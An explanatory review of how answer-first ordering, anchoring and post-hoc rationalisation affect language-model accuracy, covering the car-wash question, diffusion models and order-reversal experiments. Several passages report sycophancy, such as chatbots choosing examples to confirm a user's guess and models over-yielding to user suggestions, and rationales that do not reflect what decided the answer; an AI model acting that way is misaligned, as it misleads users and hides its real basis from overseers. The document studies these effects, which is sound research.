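# Answer-first ordering and anchoring in language models

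## What it means for an answer to come before its reasons

A language model can give an answer and then explain it, or work through the problem and then answer. For a human writer, who can go back and change the first line, the order is mostly a matter of style. Most language models cannot go back, so when they answer in the first line, they produce the answer before any of the reasons below it. Researchers who study answer-first ordering examine how it affects the answer and the reasons. Their work overlaps with research on anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to drift toward a number or an answer that came before it. Psychologists described anchoring in people in the 1970s, and researchers now measure it in language models too.

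One example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, gives it as "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 100 meters away," followed by "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put a 50-metre version to 53 models. On a single call, 42 of them chose "walk", and only five chose "drive" every time over ten calls.

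In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) describes a trial of a commercial product's prompt. One wrong reply begins "Short answer: Walk" and then covers the situation, task, action and result. The action line proposes walking over first "to confirm" and then driving the car to the wash. The reply then says the car has to be there because it is being washed, and the last line recommends driving, which contradicts the opening answer. Explaining what went wrong requires knowing how the text was produced.

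### Writing one token at a time

Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example of a model continuing the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the", and the program draws one word from this distribution. If it draws "all", that word is added to the context and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, in which "the" is the most likely next word. This repeats until the reply ends.

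Once the model has written "Walk" in the car-wash reply, the word is part of the input for every later token, just as the user's question is. Ordinary next-token sampling has no step that goes back and replaces a token, a limitation that *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) links to errors spreading through the rest of a text. The model can write a correction further down, as it did here. But a user who watches the text arrive sees "Walk" first, and software that reads only the first line misses the later correction to "Drive".

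There are exceptions, though so far they are experimental or uncommon. *Reviser* (2026) describes autoregressive models trained with a delete action. They use it in 93 to 97 per cent of their outputs, but only 15 of 68,526 deletions removed anything other than the token just generated, which makes the deletions more like typo corrections than reconsidered conclusions.

Text diffusion models start from a block of random or masked tokens and refine the whole block over many passes, so words near the end can influence words near the beginning. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, from Google DeepMind, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. The model writes longer replies in several blocks, and each finished block becomes fixed context for the next, so later blocks cannot change earlier ones. Engels and colleagues also note that most frontier systems remain autoregressive.

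### The two output orders

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, set out the two arrangements formally. Take a question, a rationale (the written reasons a model gives for an answer) and an answer. In the reasoning-first order the model writes the rationale and then the answer. In the answer-first order it writes the answer and then the rationale. For an autoregressive model the probability of the whole reply is a product of steps, and the two orders split it differently:

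Reasoning-first: P(rationale | question) × P(answer | question, rationale)

Answer-first: P(answer | question) × P(rationale | question, answer)

The vertical bar means "given". In the first line, the answer depends on the rationale. In the second, the answer depends only on the question and any instructions in the prompt, and the rationale depends on the answer.

Answer-first order can arise without an explicit request. Yu and colleagues mention business-writing conventions that put the conclusion before the arguments. They also mention structured output formats that fix the order of fields, so a summary figure may have to come before the data behind it. The product prompt in Jo's trial included the instruction to "lead with specifics" among some sixty lines of other instructions.

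The step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is called chain of thought. Many current models write it in a separate channel before the visible reply begins, which is called hidden thinking. The visible reply therefore doesn't reliably show whether the answer or the reasoning came first. A reply that opens with "Drive" may follow several pages of hidden reasoning, which makes it reasoning-first for the purposes of this report. Jo's scored trials avoided this problem because the model's thinking mode was off. From here on, a strict answer-first reply is one where the model wrote no reasoning, visible or hidden, before it gave the answer.

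Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reports what actually determined the answer, regardless of whether its argument is correct. In Wunderlich's test of the 53 models, Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose "drive" on the first call and gave as its rationale an essay about the energy needed to produce the food a walker burns. On ten further calls it produced the same essay but chose "walk" every time, so the essay is very unlikely to have determined the choice.

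### Anchors and the anchoring index

An anchor is a value that is shown before a judgment and may pull the judgment toward itself. In the classic experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, a spinner stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who had seen 10 and 45 per cent among those who had seen 65.

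Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this kind of demonstration into a measurement in 1995. They first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates then served as the low and high anchors for other participants. The usual measure of the pull is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate under the high anchor − median estimate under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

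For the spinner experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 20 ÷ 55, which is about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) applied the index to language models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* and put typical human values at 0.4 to 0.6. They asked each question a hundred times under each anchor and compared the medians. They took the absolute value of the index because, on a few questions, some models' estimates moved in the opposite direction from the anchors. A model pushed away from an anchor therefore scores the same as one pulled toward it.

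The index needs a numerical answer, so it can't be applied to a choice such as "walk or drive". For choices between options, the equivalent test is whether stating an option makes the model choose it more often. The 100 metres in the car-wash question is a number and does mislead models, but it works as a cue that favours walking, not as an anchor in this sense. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call the resulting error "salience bias", in which a prominent but irrelevant detail leads the model to overlook an unstated requirement of the task.

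This report uses the broader term "stated answer" for any answer already in the text when the model continues it, whoever put it there. It can be the model's own, like "Short answer: Walk." It can also come from the user or from a document the user supplies. *CBEval* (2024) includes a prompt that gives a friend's guess of 750 for the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar and then asks the model to guess. A stated answer can even be an irrelevant number, as in one of Huang and colleagues' prompts, which mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asks for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. Developers also supply stated answers when they give a model the correct solution to a problem, ask it to write reasoning that leads there, and use the result as training text.

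It makes sense for these sources to have different effects. A friend's guess is some evidence about the answer, so shifting an estimate toward it is not necessarily an error. Shifting toward a slot machine's number is an error, because that number is unrelated to the answer.

### Three effects and the comparisons that separate them

When an answer comes before its reasons, three things can go wrong, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

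The first effect is lost computation. The model answers before it can work through the problem in writing, which makes problems with several steps harder. This effect does not depend on an earlier answer influencing the model. To isolate it, researchers ask the same questions in both output orders, with no answer stated in advance, and compare accuracy. Asking for the answer alone is a useful extra condition. If answer-only and answer-first replies are equally accurate, and both are less accurate than reasoning-first replies, the missing reasoning accounts for the gap.

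The car-wash error appears under these conditions. Li and colleagues gave seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the question at 100 metres, appended a marker for the final answer, and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The models could not reason first and had no earlier answer to follow. Six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability on all six phrasings of the question. As the researchers increased the distance, those six switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although driving is right at any distance. These models thus produce the mistaken "walk" directly from the question, and written reasoning gives them a chance to correct it.

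Jo's first study suggests how much reasoning before answering can help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 trials with the bare question, but passed 85 per cent under a prompt that made it spell out the situation and the task before recommending an action. This is weaker evidence about order than it looks, because the second prompt also asked what needed to be accomplished, which is a hint in a puzzle that tests whether the model forgets the goal. A clean test would use the same instructions and change only their order.

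Even when a model reasons first, its answer may not follow from its reasoning. Wu and colleagues built 1,145 questions with similar hidden impossibilities and found that models often identified the problem in their reply but went along with the request anyway. One model, GLM-5.1, did this on 44 per cent of the questions. It complied in 86 per cent of the replies in which it explicitly recognised the problem.

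Anchoring differs in that it requires a judgment after the stated answer. Isolating it means varying the stated value while holding everything else fixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares estimates with and without an anchor. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compares a high hint with a low one and checks that the answers differ in the same direction as the hints. The high-low design is safer because adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the number in it, whereas two prompts that differ only in the number leave few other explanations for a change.

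A fall in accuracy under answer-first prompting does not by itself show anchoring. In a strict answer-first reply, the rationale comes too late to change the answer, and there is no earlier answer to anchor it. Yu and colleagues measured large falls in accuracy when an autoregressive model had to answer first, and lost computation is enough to explain them, though the wording of the instruction might also contribute because it comes before the answer. Anchoring can only affect what the model writes after its answer, such as a "bottom line" at the end of the same reply or a response to the user's request to check its work. To test for it in the car-wash reply, one would replace "Walk" with "Drive" in the first line, let the model continue from there, and see whether its closing recommendation changed.

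In post-hoc rationalisation, the model writes reasons to fit an answer that was fixed without them. Measuring accuracy doesn't detect this, because a model can rationalise a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. A better test is to give the model different stated answers to the same question and compare the rationales. If it argues confidently for whichever answer it is given, the reasons depend on the answer. A related test plants a hint that demonstrably changes the answer and checks whether the rationale mentions it. This test also works on reasoning-first replies, where the model may have settled on an answer internally before the reasoning began.

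Jo reads the car-wash reply as post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model had already committed to "Walk" and wrote the breakdown to justify it. The text only partly supports this, because a rationalisation of "Walk" should have defended walking, and this reply ended up recommending the car. Wu and colleagues print a clearer example, a reply that tells the user to walk, lists three reasons, and allows that driving might suit someone with mobility issues. In Jo's example, the part that looks most like reasoning distorted to fit the answer is the odd proposal to walk over first "to confirm". The model may have added it to accommodate the word it had already written, but it is equally possible that the short distance prompted both "Walk" and the proposal, and a single reply is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

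## Why order matters in theory

Probability theory alone gives no reason for a model's answers to depend on whether it reasons before answering. If q is the question, r the rationale and a the answer, the reasoning-first product given earlier is p(r | q) × p(a | q, r), and the answer-first product is p(a | q) × p(r | q, a).

Suppose all four terms came from one joint distribution, meaning a single consistent set of probabilities for every pairing of a rationale with an answer. By the chain rule of probability, both products would equal the same number, p(a, r | q). Adding up that number over every possible rationale gives the overall rate of an answer:

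p(a | q) = the sum, over all r, of p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

The left side of the equation is how often a model gives the answer when it answers first, and the right side is how often it reaches that answer when it reasons first. If the model's probabilities were consistent, the two would be equal, so a model that is right 70 per cent of the time after reasoning would also be right 70 per cent of the time when it answers first. A difference in accuracy between the two orders therefore means that the model's probabilities are inconsistent.

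Models trained on the same text in different token orders may not assign it the same probability. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that under a true distribution, a text has the same total probability whatever order its tokens are predicted in. They then trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, some reading forward, some backward and some in a fixed scrambled order. The forward and backward models' scores for texts had correlations above 0.99, but the forward models consistently predicted the text slightly better, and the gap widened with model size. The scrambled models did much worse. The experiment compared separate models trained on different token orders, so it does not measure the gap between two output orders within one model.

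### A fixed amount of work before the first word

A reasoning-first model can write one rationale and answer from it without computing the sum over possible rationales. Over many runs, its answers occur at the rates given by that sum. An answer-first model would need the result of the sum before writing anything. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) points out that this means averaging over a vast set of rationales. If the text could go one of two ways at just 100 places, there would be about 10^30 possible rationales.

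No general shortcut is known for computing the probability that a model will reach a given answer after reasoning. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, construct a model that writes a random true-or-false value for each variable in a logical formula and then stops if those values make the formula true. Each step is easy to compute, but the probability of stopping at that point equals the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Counting those assignments is #P-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. The probability of an answer after reasoning is a similar sum, taken over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it. This is a worst-case result, and a network can learn good shortcuts for many ordinary questions, such as recalling a capital city.

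Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that for some distributions, the next-symbol probabilities are NP-hard to compute even though scoring a complete string is easy. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no amount of training data fixes this unless the model's size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

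The limit is more concrete for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A longer prompt adds work that can be done in parallel, but it does not add layers. The network's depth therefore limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, while writing T intermediate steps raises that number to T, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). One example is tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, each applied to the result of the last. Researchers widely conjecture that a fixed-depth network cannot do this for series of every length. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought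 inside TC0, roughly the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. With unlimited chain of thought, transformers can simulate any computer program.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an interpretable step such as written reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that its version of the measure mostly tracks the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Newer models may well make better use of their layers, but the number of steps available before the first word has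 changed little. Designs that feed internal states forward without turning them into words could raise that number a great deal. The argument also does not carry over directly to diffusion models, which need not write left to right.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute part of the gap between direct and step-by-step answers to training data rather than network depth. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name Paris and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France directly to the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can combine two facts that are common in its training data, whereas a direct answer relies on a rare pairing. They proved that, for a simple chain of variables where training shows only neighbouring pairs, direct estimates between distant variables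 are more biased than estimates that go through the variables in between. The proof places no limit on the network's computing power, so a deeper network would not remove this gap. When they trained models on artificial data, intermediate steps helped only if the data had this local structure.

### Which reasons follow a stated answer

Once the answer is on the page, the model writes its rationale from p(r | q, a). If the probabilities did come from one joint distribution, Bayes' rule would determine this term:

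p(r | q, a) = p(r | q) × p(a | q, r) ÷ p(a | q)

The last two terms compare how often this rationale leads to the stated answer with how often rationales lead to it on average. Once the answer is stated, a rationale that leads to it twice as often as average becomes twice as common, and one that almost never leads to it almost disappears. Rationales written after an answer therefore over-represent those that would have produced it, whether the answer is right or wrong, and even without any motive to defend it.

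Take a question like the car wash, with one deciding premise. Suppose that a model reasoning from scratch notices the premise 70 per cent of the time and then answers correctly with probability 0.95. When it misses the premise, it answers correctly with probability 0.10. A thousand reasoning-first replies would divide like this:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the premise | 665 | 35 | 700 |
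| Misses the premise | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

Reasoning first gives the right answer 69.5 per cent of the time. If the answer comes first and the model then writes a rationale consistent with it, the rationale misses the premise in 270 of 305 cases (88.5 per cent) when the answer is wrong, compared with 30 of 695 (about 4 per cent) when it is right.

How often answer-first rationales miss the premise depends on the first guess, because they miss it 88.5 per cent of the time after a wrong guess and 4.3 per cent after a right one. If a quick guess is wrong 80 per cent of the time, they miss the premise about 72 per cent of the time (0.80 × 88.5 + 0.20 × 4.3), against 30 per cent for reasoning-first. If the guess were wrong only 30.5 per cent of the time, as it would be if both orders followed the same joint distribution, the answer-first rate would also be 30 per cent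 and order would make no difference. In this example, answering first loses computation, which makes the first guess worse, and conditioning on a wrong guess then makes the rationale more likely to miss the premise.

A real model need not follow Bayes' rule exactly. Pachet and Roy's distinction between a fixed beginning and a fixed ending explains why. Continuing from a fixed beginning is easy, because the model keeps writing as usual. Sampling text that leads up to a fixed ending is generally hard, because it again requires the sum over continuations. Putting the answer first makes sampling easy, but the model then relies on what it learned about text that follows an answer, which may differ from the reasoning that would have led to that answer. The 88.5 per cent is therefore what a consistent model would do, and a model that often corrects its own mistakes would do better.

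Developers use the same reweighting to improve training. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They show mathematically that this raises the average chance that a rationale leads to the correct answer. In the car-wash-style example, the chance would rise from 69.5 to about 91 per cent. They also took 50 hard questions that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had failed in eight attempts each, and gave it the answers. GPT-5 judged the resulting reasoning coherent for more than half of the questions. However, the prompt told Qwen to write as if discovering the solution for the first time, so this does not show that the model could have found the answer that way.

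*Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) proves that conditioning on the reference answer gives reasoning at least as useful, on average, as reasoning without it, provided that the paths more likely to reach that answer are not, on average, less useful. A wrong stated answer can easily break this condition, because the paths that reach it tend to contain an oversight.

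The reweighting also affects how strongly a rationale supports its answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analysed a chatbot that selects examples to fit whatever hypothesis a user has just stated. A user who takes those examples for independent evidence becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. In their experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule behind sequences of three numbers. Of those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random sequences that obeyed it. An answer-first rationale invites the same mistake, because the answer helped to select the reasons. Readers can still get real evidence by checking a fact or calculation in the rationale.

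### When yielding to a stated answer is rational

Bayes' rule also gives a standard for how far a model should yield to someone else's stated answer. Suppose a question has two options, a model believes one of them with probability b, and a source that is right 80 per cent of the time names the other. If the source's errors are independent of the model's own information, the updated belief is:

0.2b ÷ (0.2b + 0.8(1 − b))

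Suppose a model meets a contradiction that is four times as likely if its answer is wrong as if it is right. Its confidence should fall from 99 per cent to about 96, or from 50 per cent to 20. The same contradiction should therefore barely affect a confident model but change the answer of an undecided one. An irrelevant number should affect neither. The model's own quick guess should also get little weight once the model has reasoned properly, because the guess came from the same question and added no information.

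Counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't show whether it was right to do so. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for its prior belief and for how likely some evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. It uses these to calculate the belief the model ought to reach, then compares that with the belief the model states. This tests whether the model's beliefs are consistent with each other, so a model with badly mistaken beliefs could pass. *BASIL* also compares how much the model shifts toward an opinion from an unnamed third party and toward the same opinion from the user. It treats the extra shift toward the user as sycophancy, or excessive agreement.

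Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that current models adjust in the right direction to a source's stated accuracy. They gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly, added a source's claim for a wrong option, and asked for the option letter alone. The models adopted the wrong option more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 per cent. Most questions in the test set, MMLU-Pro, have ten options, so a source that is right 20 per cent of the time beats chance, and its claim is weak evidence for the option it names. On a two-option question, the same claim would be evidence against that option. One cannot say whether the models moved by the right amount without knowing how sure they were beforehand.

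Resisting the user's suggestions is not enough to show good judgment, because some suggestions are correct. In one comparison, half of the suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made, and Claude Opus 5 was harder than Claude Sonnet 5 both to mislead and to correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source presented as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent.

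### Is anchoring unavoidable?

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make the stronger claim that reading and writing in sequence makes anchoring mathematically inevitable. They assume that the network's attention, which determines how much each position draws on others, is never negative and is positive somewhere. They also assume that no position can draw on later ones, a restriction called causal masking, and that the output depends on both the tokens' content and their position.

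Their anchoring theorem uses the first two assumptions. If an anchor comes before a question, they argue, some attention flows from the question back to the anchor, so the estimate must carry some information about the anchor even when the anchor is irrelevant. Formally, the mutual information between estimate and anchor, given the question, is greater than zero. According to a companion theorem, some reordering of some input will change the output. According to another, removing order effects exactly by averaging over every order of n items takes n! runs of the model, which is already 40,320 for eight items. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes far fewer runs and leaves a small error.

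Most deployed language models use causal masking, so the assumptions largely fit them, but the conclusions are weaker than the word "bias" suggests. A model that distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", as it should, satisfies the reordering theorem. The proof of the anchoring theorem has a gap, because attention to an anchor does not guarantee any effect on the output. A network whose last layer discards its input and gives all tokens equal probability would satisfy both assumptions and show no anchoring. In ordinary models, some trace of the anchor probably does reach the output probabilities, but the effect may be far too small to change an answer. Mutual information also does not measure the direction of an effect, so a model pushed away from the anchor would count as well.

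The paper estimates a minimum size for the effect of 3.2 nats of information, which it calls an order-of-magnitude figure. That minimum cannot apply to a standard high-or-low anchor, which has only two values and so conveys at most 0.69 nats. The supporting tests used twelve models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found anchoring rates between 38 and 51 per cent for the six models listed. Those rates are evidence that the models anchored, but the theorem did not predict them. The theorem also does not rule out a near-zero effect in newer models that reason before answering.

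Wu, Guo and Yiu also tested people. The 289 participants in the analysis made eight estimates, such as the length of the Mississippi, after reading background information. Some saw a high or low anchor before the information and others saw it afterwards. They scored each estimate by dividing its distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor. A score of 0 means the estimate landed on the anchor, so lower scores mean a stronger pull, which is the opposite of the usual anchoring index. The average was 0.51 with the anchor first and 0.68 with the anchor last, so the anchor had a stronger effect when people saw it first.

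The reported effect size for this difference is 0.52 standard deviations, inside the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the reported means and test statistic imply about 0.76 to 0.79, which is outside it. The prediction also depends little on the theory. The part derived from language models is a factor of about 0.05, which has to be multiplied by between 7 and 11 to reach the predicted range, and that multiplier is a constant calibrated on earlier studies of people. The experiment is decent evidence that order matters to people, who may simply form an opinion from the background information before they see a late anchor. It does not test causal masking, since people can go back and reconsider what they read earlier.

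## Experiments that reverse the order of answer and reasoning

Researchers compared the two output orders before chatbots were common. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain each decision. A network that gave its answer and then explained it was right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for a two-stage version that wrote an explanation and then predicted the answer from it. The second stage received only the explanation, so it lacked any information from the original sentences that the explanation left out.

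Wei and colleagues (2022) found a much larger difference in the opposite direction in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper that made the technique popular. They gave LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, a few worked examples followed by problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. LaMDA solved about 14 per cent of the problems when the examples put the steps before the answer, and about 6 per cent when the steps came after the answer or were left out. The equal scores in the last two cases suggest that answering first lowers accuracy because the model cannot use the steps to work out the answer.

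### Early tests on questions about texts

Arithmetic suits step-by-step work unusually well, but Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four models on three reading tasks. The first was a synthetic puzzle in which the model must combine two facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", to say who hangs out with a student. The second used questions about several paragraphs, some of them misleading, and the third used the sentence pairs from *e-SNLI*.

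The strongest model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored 5 to 6 percentage points higher on all three tasks when it reasoned before answering. The older models were less consistent. All of them scored higher on the paragraph questions when they reasoned first, but on the sentence pairs InstructGPT scored 59.4 per cent when it answered first and only 41.8 per cent when it explained first. Scores also varied by several points depending on the examples in the prompt, so the smaller gaps are only suggestive.

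Ye and Durrett also checked whether the rationales supported the answers and got the facts right. On the synthetic puzzle, 95 per cent of the rationales that InstructGPT wrote after its answer supported that answer, compared with 65 per cent of those it wrote before. But only 52 per cent of the rationales written after the answer got the puzzle's facts right, compared with 73 per cent of those written before. The other three models showed the same pattern on this task, as expected from the reweighting argument in the previous section. On the paragraph questions, however, InstructGPT's rationales supported its answers more often when it wrote the rationales first.

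In 2024 many chatbots answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and then gave reasons to support it. Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, noticed that Claude could get the comparison right when asked normally but wrong when told to answer first. Xie turned this into a consistency test by asking each multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer first and once with the reasoning first, and counting how often the two answers agreed. Across four models and four question sets, agreement ranged from 66 to 90 per cent.

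Accuracy changed much less than the answers did. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answers to 34 per cent of the questions in LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, when the order was reversed, yet it scored 62.2 per cent reasoning first and 60.4 per cent answering first. Most of the changes either offset each other or replaced one wrong answer with another. Llama 3.1 70B scored 5.7 points higher when reasoning first on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 3.4 points lower on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Running the same prompt twice might also have changed some answers, so the disagreement rate probably overstates the effect of order.

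Claude's answers to two questions in Xie's study show how each order can go wrong. One question was whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When Claude answered before reasoning, it said no, then mentioned Wole Soyinka's literature prize and argued that a prize to a citizen does not count as a prize to the country. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka and answered yes, which the test counts as correct. The other question was when to watch out for vampires. When Claude answered first, it said vampires aren't real. When it reasoned first, it also noted that they are fictional, but then worked through vampire lore and concluded that one should watch out at night.

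### An autoregressive model against two diffusion models

*Thinking Out of Order*, by Yu and colleagues, reports some of the largest order effects. They compared three models of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B, which is autoregressive; LLaDA-8B, a text diffusion model trained from scratch; and Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from the weights of an autoregressive model.

For the mathematics problems, the reasoning-first prompt asked for a careful chain of thought under the heading "Reasoning:" and then a final number under "Answer:". The answer-first prompt swapped the headings and also required the reply to begin with the word "Answer:". This difference in wording may have had some effect separate from that of the order, but it also made it harder for a model to write reasoning before its answer.

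The problems came from GSM8K, Math500 (a set of harder competition problems) and a new test called ReasonOrderQA. Each of the 1,000 problems in ReasonOrderQA hides three or four numbers in about a thousand tokens of irrelevant text, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7". The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula, which has one of four levels of difficulty, from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W. Unlike ordinary maths problems, this test separates finding the inputs from calculating with them.

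Yu and colleagues summarise the results as a relative fall of up to 67 per cent for Qwen and at most 14 per cent for LLaDA, but these figures seem to mix percentage points with relative percentages. LLaDA's fall on GSM8K appears as both 2 and 4 per cent, which makes sense if it lost 2 percentage points from a score of about 55. Read the same way, Qwen lost 67 points on GSM8K, from about 90 per cent to 23, a relative fall of roughly 74 per cent. Dream, a diffusion model, lost 46 points on GSM8K, 11 on Math500 and 16 on ReasonOrderQA, so a model of this type can still depend heavily on order, perhaps because of how its developers trained it.

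For ReasonOrderQA the accuracies themselves are available, including those for LLaDA under different rules for choosing which token to write next:

| Model and rule | Reasoning-first | Answer-first | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68.0% |
| LLaDA, largest lead over the runner-up | 74.7% | 60.0% | 19.7% |
| LLaDA, most confident token (default) | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17.0% |
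| LLaDA, lowest overall uncertainty | 60.4% | 54.5% | 9.8% |
| LLaDA, random position | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15.0% |
| LLaDA, strictly left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26.3% |

With its default rule, LLaDA's score falls by 17 per cent when it answers first, somewhat more than the 14 per cent in the summary. Absolute scores matter more when choosing a model. Qwen scored far higher than any version of LLaDA when it reasoned first, but about half as high as LLaDA's default version when it answered first. The rule with the smallest relative fall also had one of the lowest reasoning-first scores, so a model can look robust to order partly because its reasoning-first score is already low. If a document needs the answer at the top, a developer could let Qwen reason first and then use ordinary software to move the answer up. This would keep Qwen's score of 91.8 per cent, but the user would have to wait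 for the answer.

### How diffusion delays an uncertain answer

In these tests LLaDA started with 256 masked positions. At each step the network predicted a token for every masked position. Under the default rule, the program kept the prediction with the highest probability and masked the others again. An easy word near the end of the reply could therefore appear before a hard number at the beginning.

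On ReasonOrderQA, LLaDA's average confidence in its answer fell from about 0.99 on the easiest formula to about 0.55 on the hardest. Under the default rule, it filled in the answer around step 10 for X + Y + Z, around step 63 for (X + Y) × Z and around step 203 for the hardest formula. Under the strict left-to-right rule, it filled in the answer between steps 10 and 13 at every level. Even under the default rule, it wrote the easiest answers before most of their rationales and still got more than 95 per cent of them right, so it could add three small numbers without written steps.

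Delaying the answer explains only part of LLaDA's advantage. LLaDA scored 57.3 per cent in the answer-first format with the default rule and 47.2 per cent when it had to write from left to right, so the flexible order added about 10 points. Qwen scored 29.4 per cent, another 18 points lower. The remaining gap must come from other differences between the models, such as how well each calculates without written steps or handles an unusual format.

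The delay also depends on the network being less confident in the answer than in the reasoning. For X + Y − Z, it became confident in an answer almost as early as in the numbers it had to find. The program fixed the answer around step 13, and accuracy levelled off at about 55 per cent. For (X + Y) × Z, the answer came later, and accuracy rose from about 25 per cent at step 20 to about 35 per cent by the end. On the hardest formula, the program waited until step 203 to fix the answer, but the calculation was too hard for LLaDA, which solved only 1 problem in 109.

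Long replies cause another problem. When Yu and colleagues allowed 64 tokens, the network's internal predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps. With 256 tokens this took 20 to 87 steps, and accuracy stopped improving earlier. Hard problems need room for more reasoning, but the extra room made it harder for the network to identify which parts to settle first. Writing in blocks, as DiffusionGemma does, might ease this, but an answer in the first block could then draw only on reasoning in that block.

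### Where answering first does as well or better

Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label documents and quote the passages that justified each label. The tasks included deciding whether a research abstract supports a claim and whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. On four of the five datasets, GPT-4 was 3.6 to 5.2 points more accurate when it gave the label first, and three of those gaps were statistically significant. Gemini showed no significant difference.

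On the fifth dataset, GPT-4 scored 88.8 per cent when it quoted first and 87.0 per cent when it labelled first. The 88.8 per cent covers only the 179 of the 300 documents for which it quoted a genuine passage, so this one result in favour of quoting first is weak.

Listing quotations involves little of the step-by-step work that helps with arithmetic, so a model that labels first misses little useful computation. Asking for quotations first may even make the labels less accurate. Elbakian and Carton found that wrong labels were associated more often with quoting misleading passages than with missing important ones. If a comment contains no personal attack, a model asked for evidence may quote something harmless and then treat it as an attack.

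Small models can have a more basic problem in that their reasoning is often wrong. In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Large and T5-Large, each with under a billion parameters, on rationales written by GPT-3.5. They trained one version of each model to reason first and another to answer first, which they call "post-thinking". The answer-first version did better on nine of twelve datasets for both models and tied on one more.

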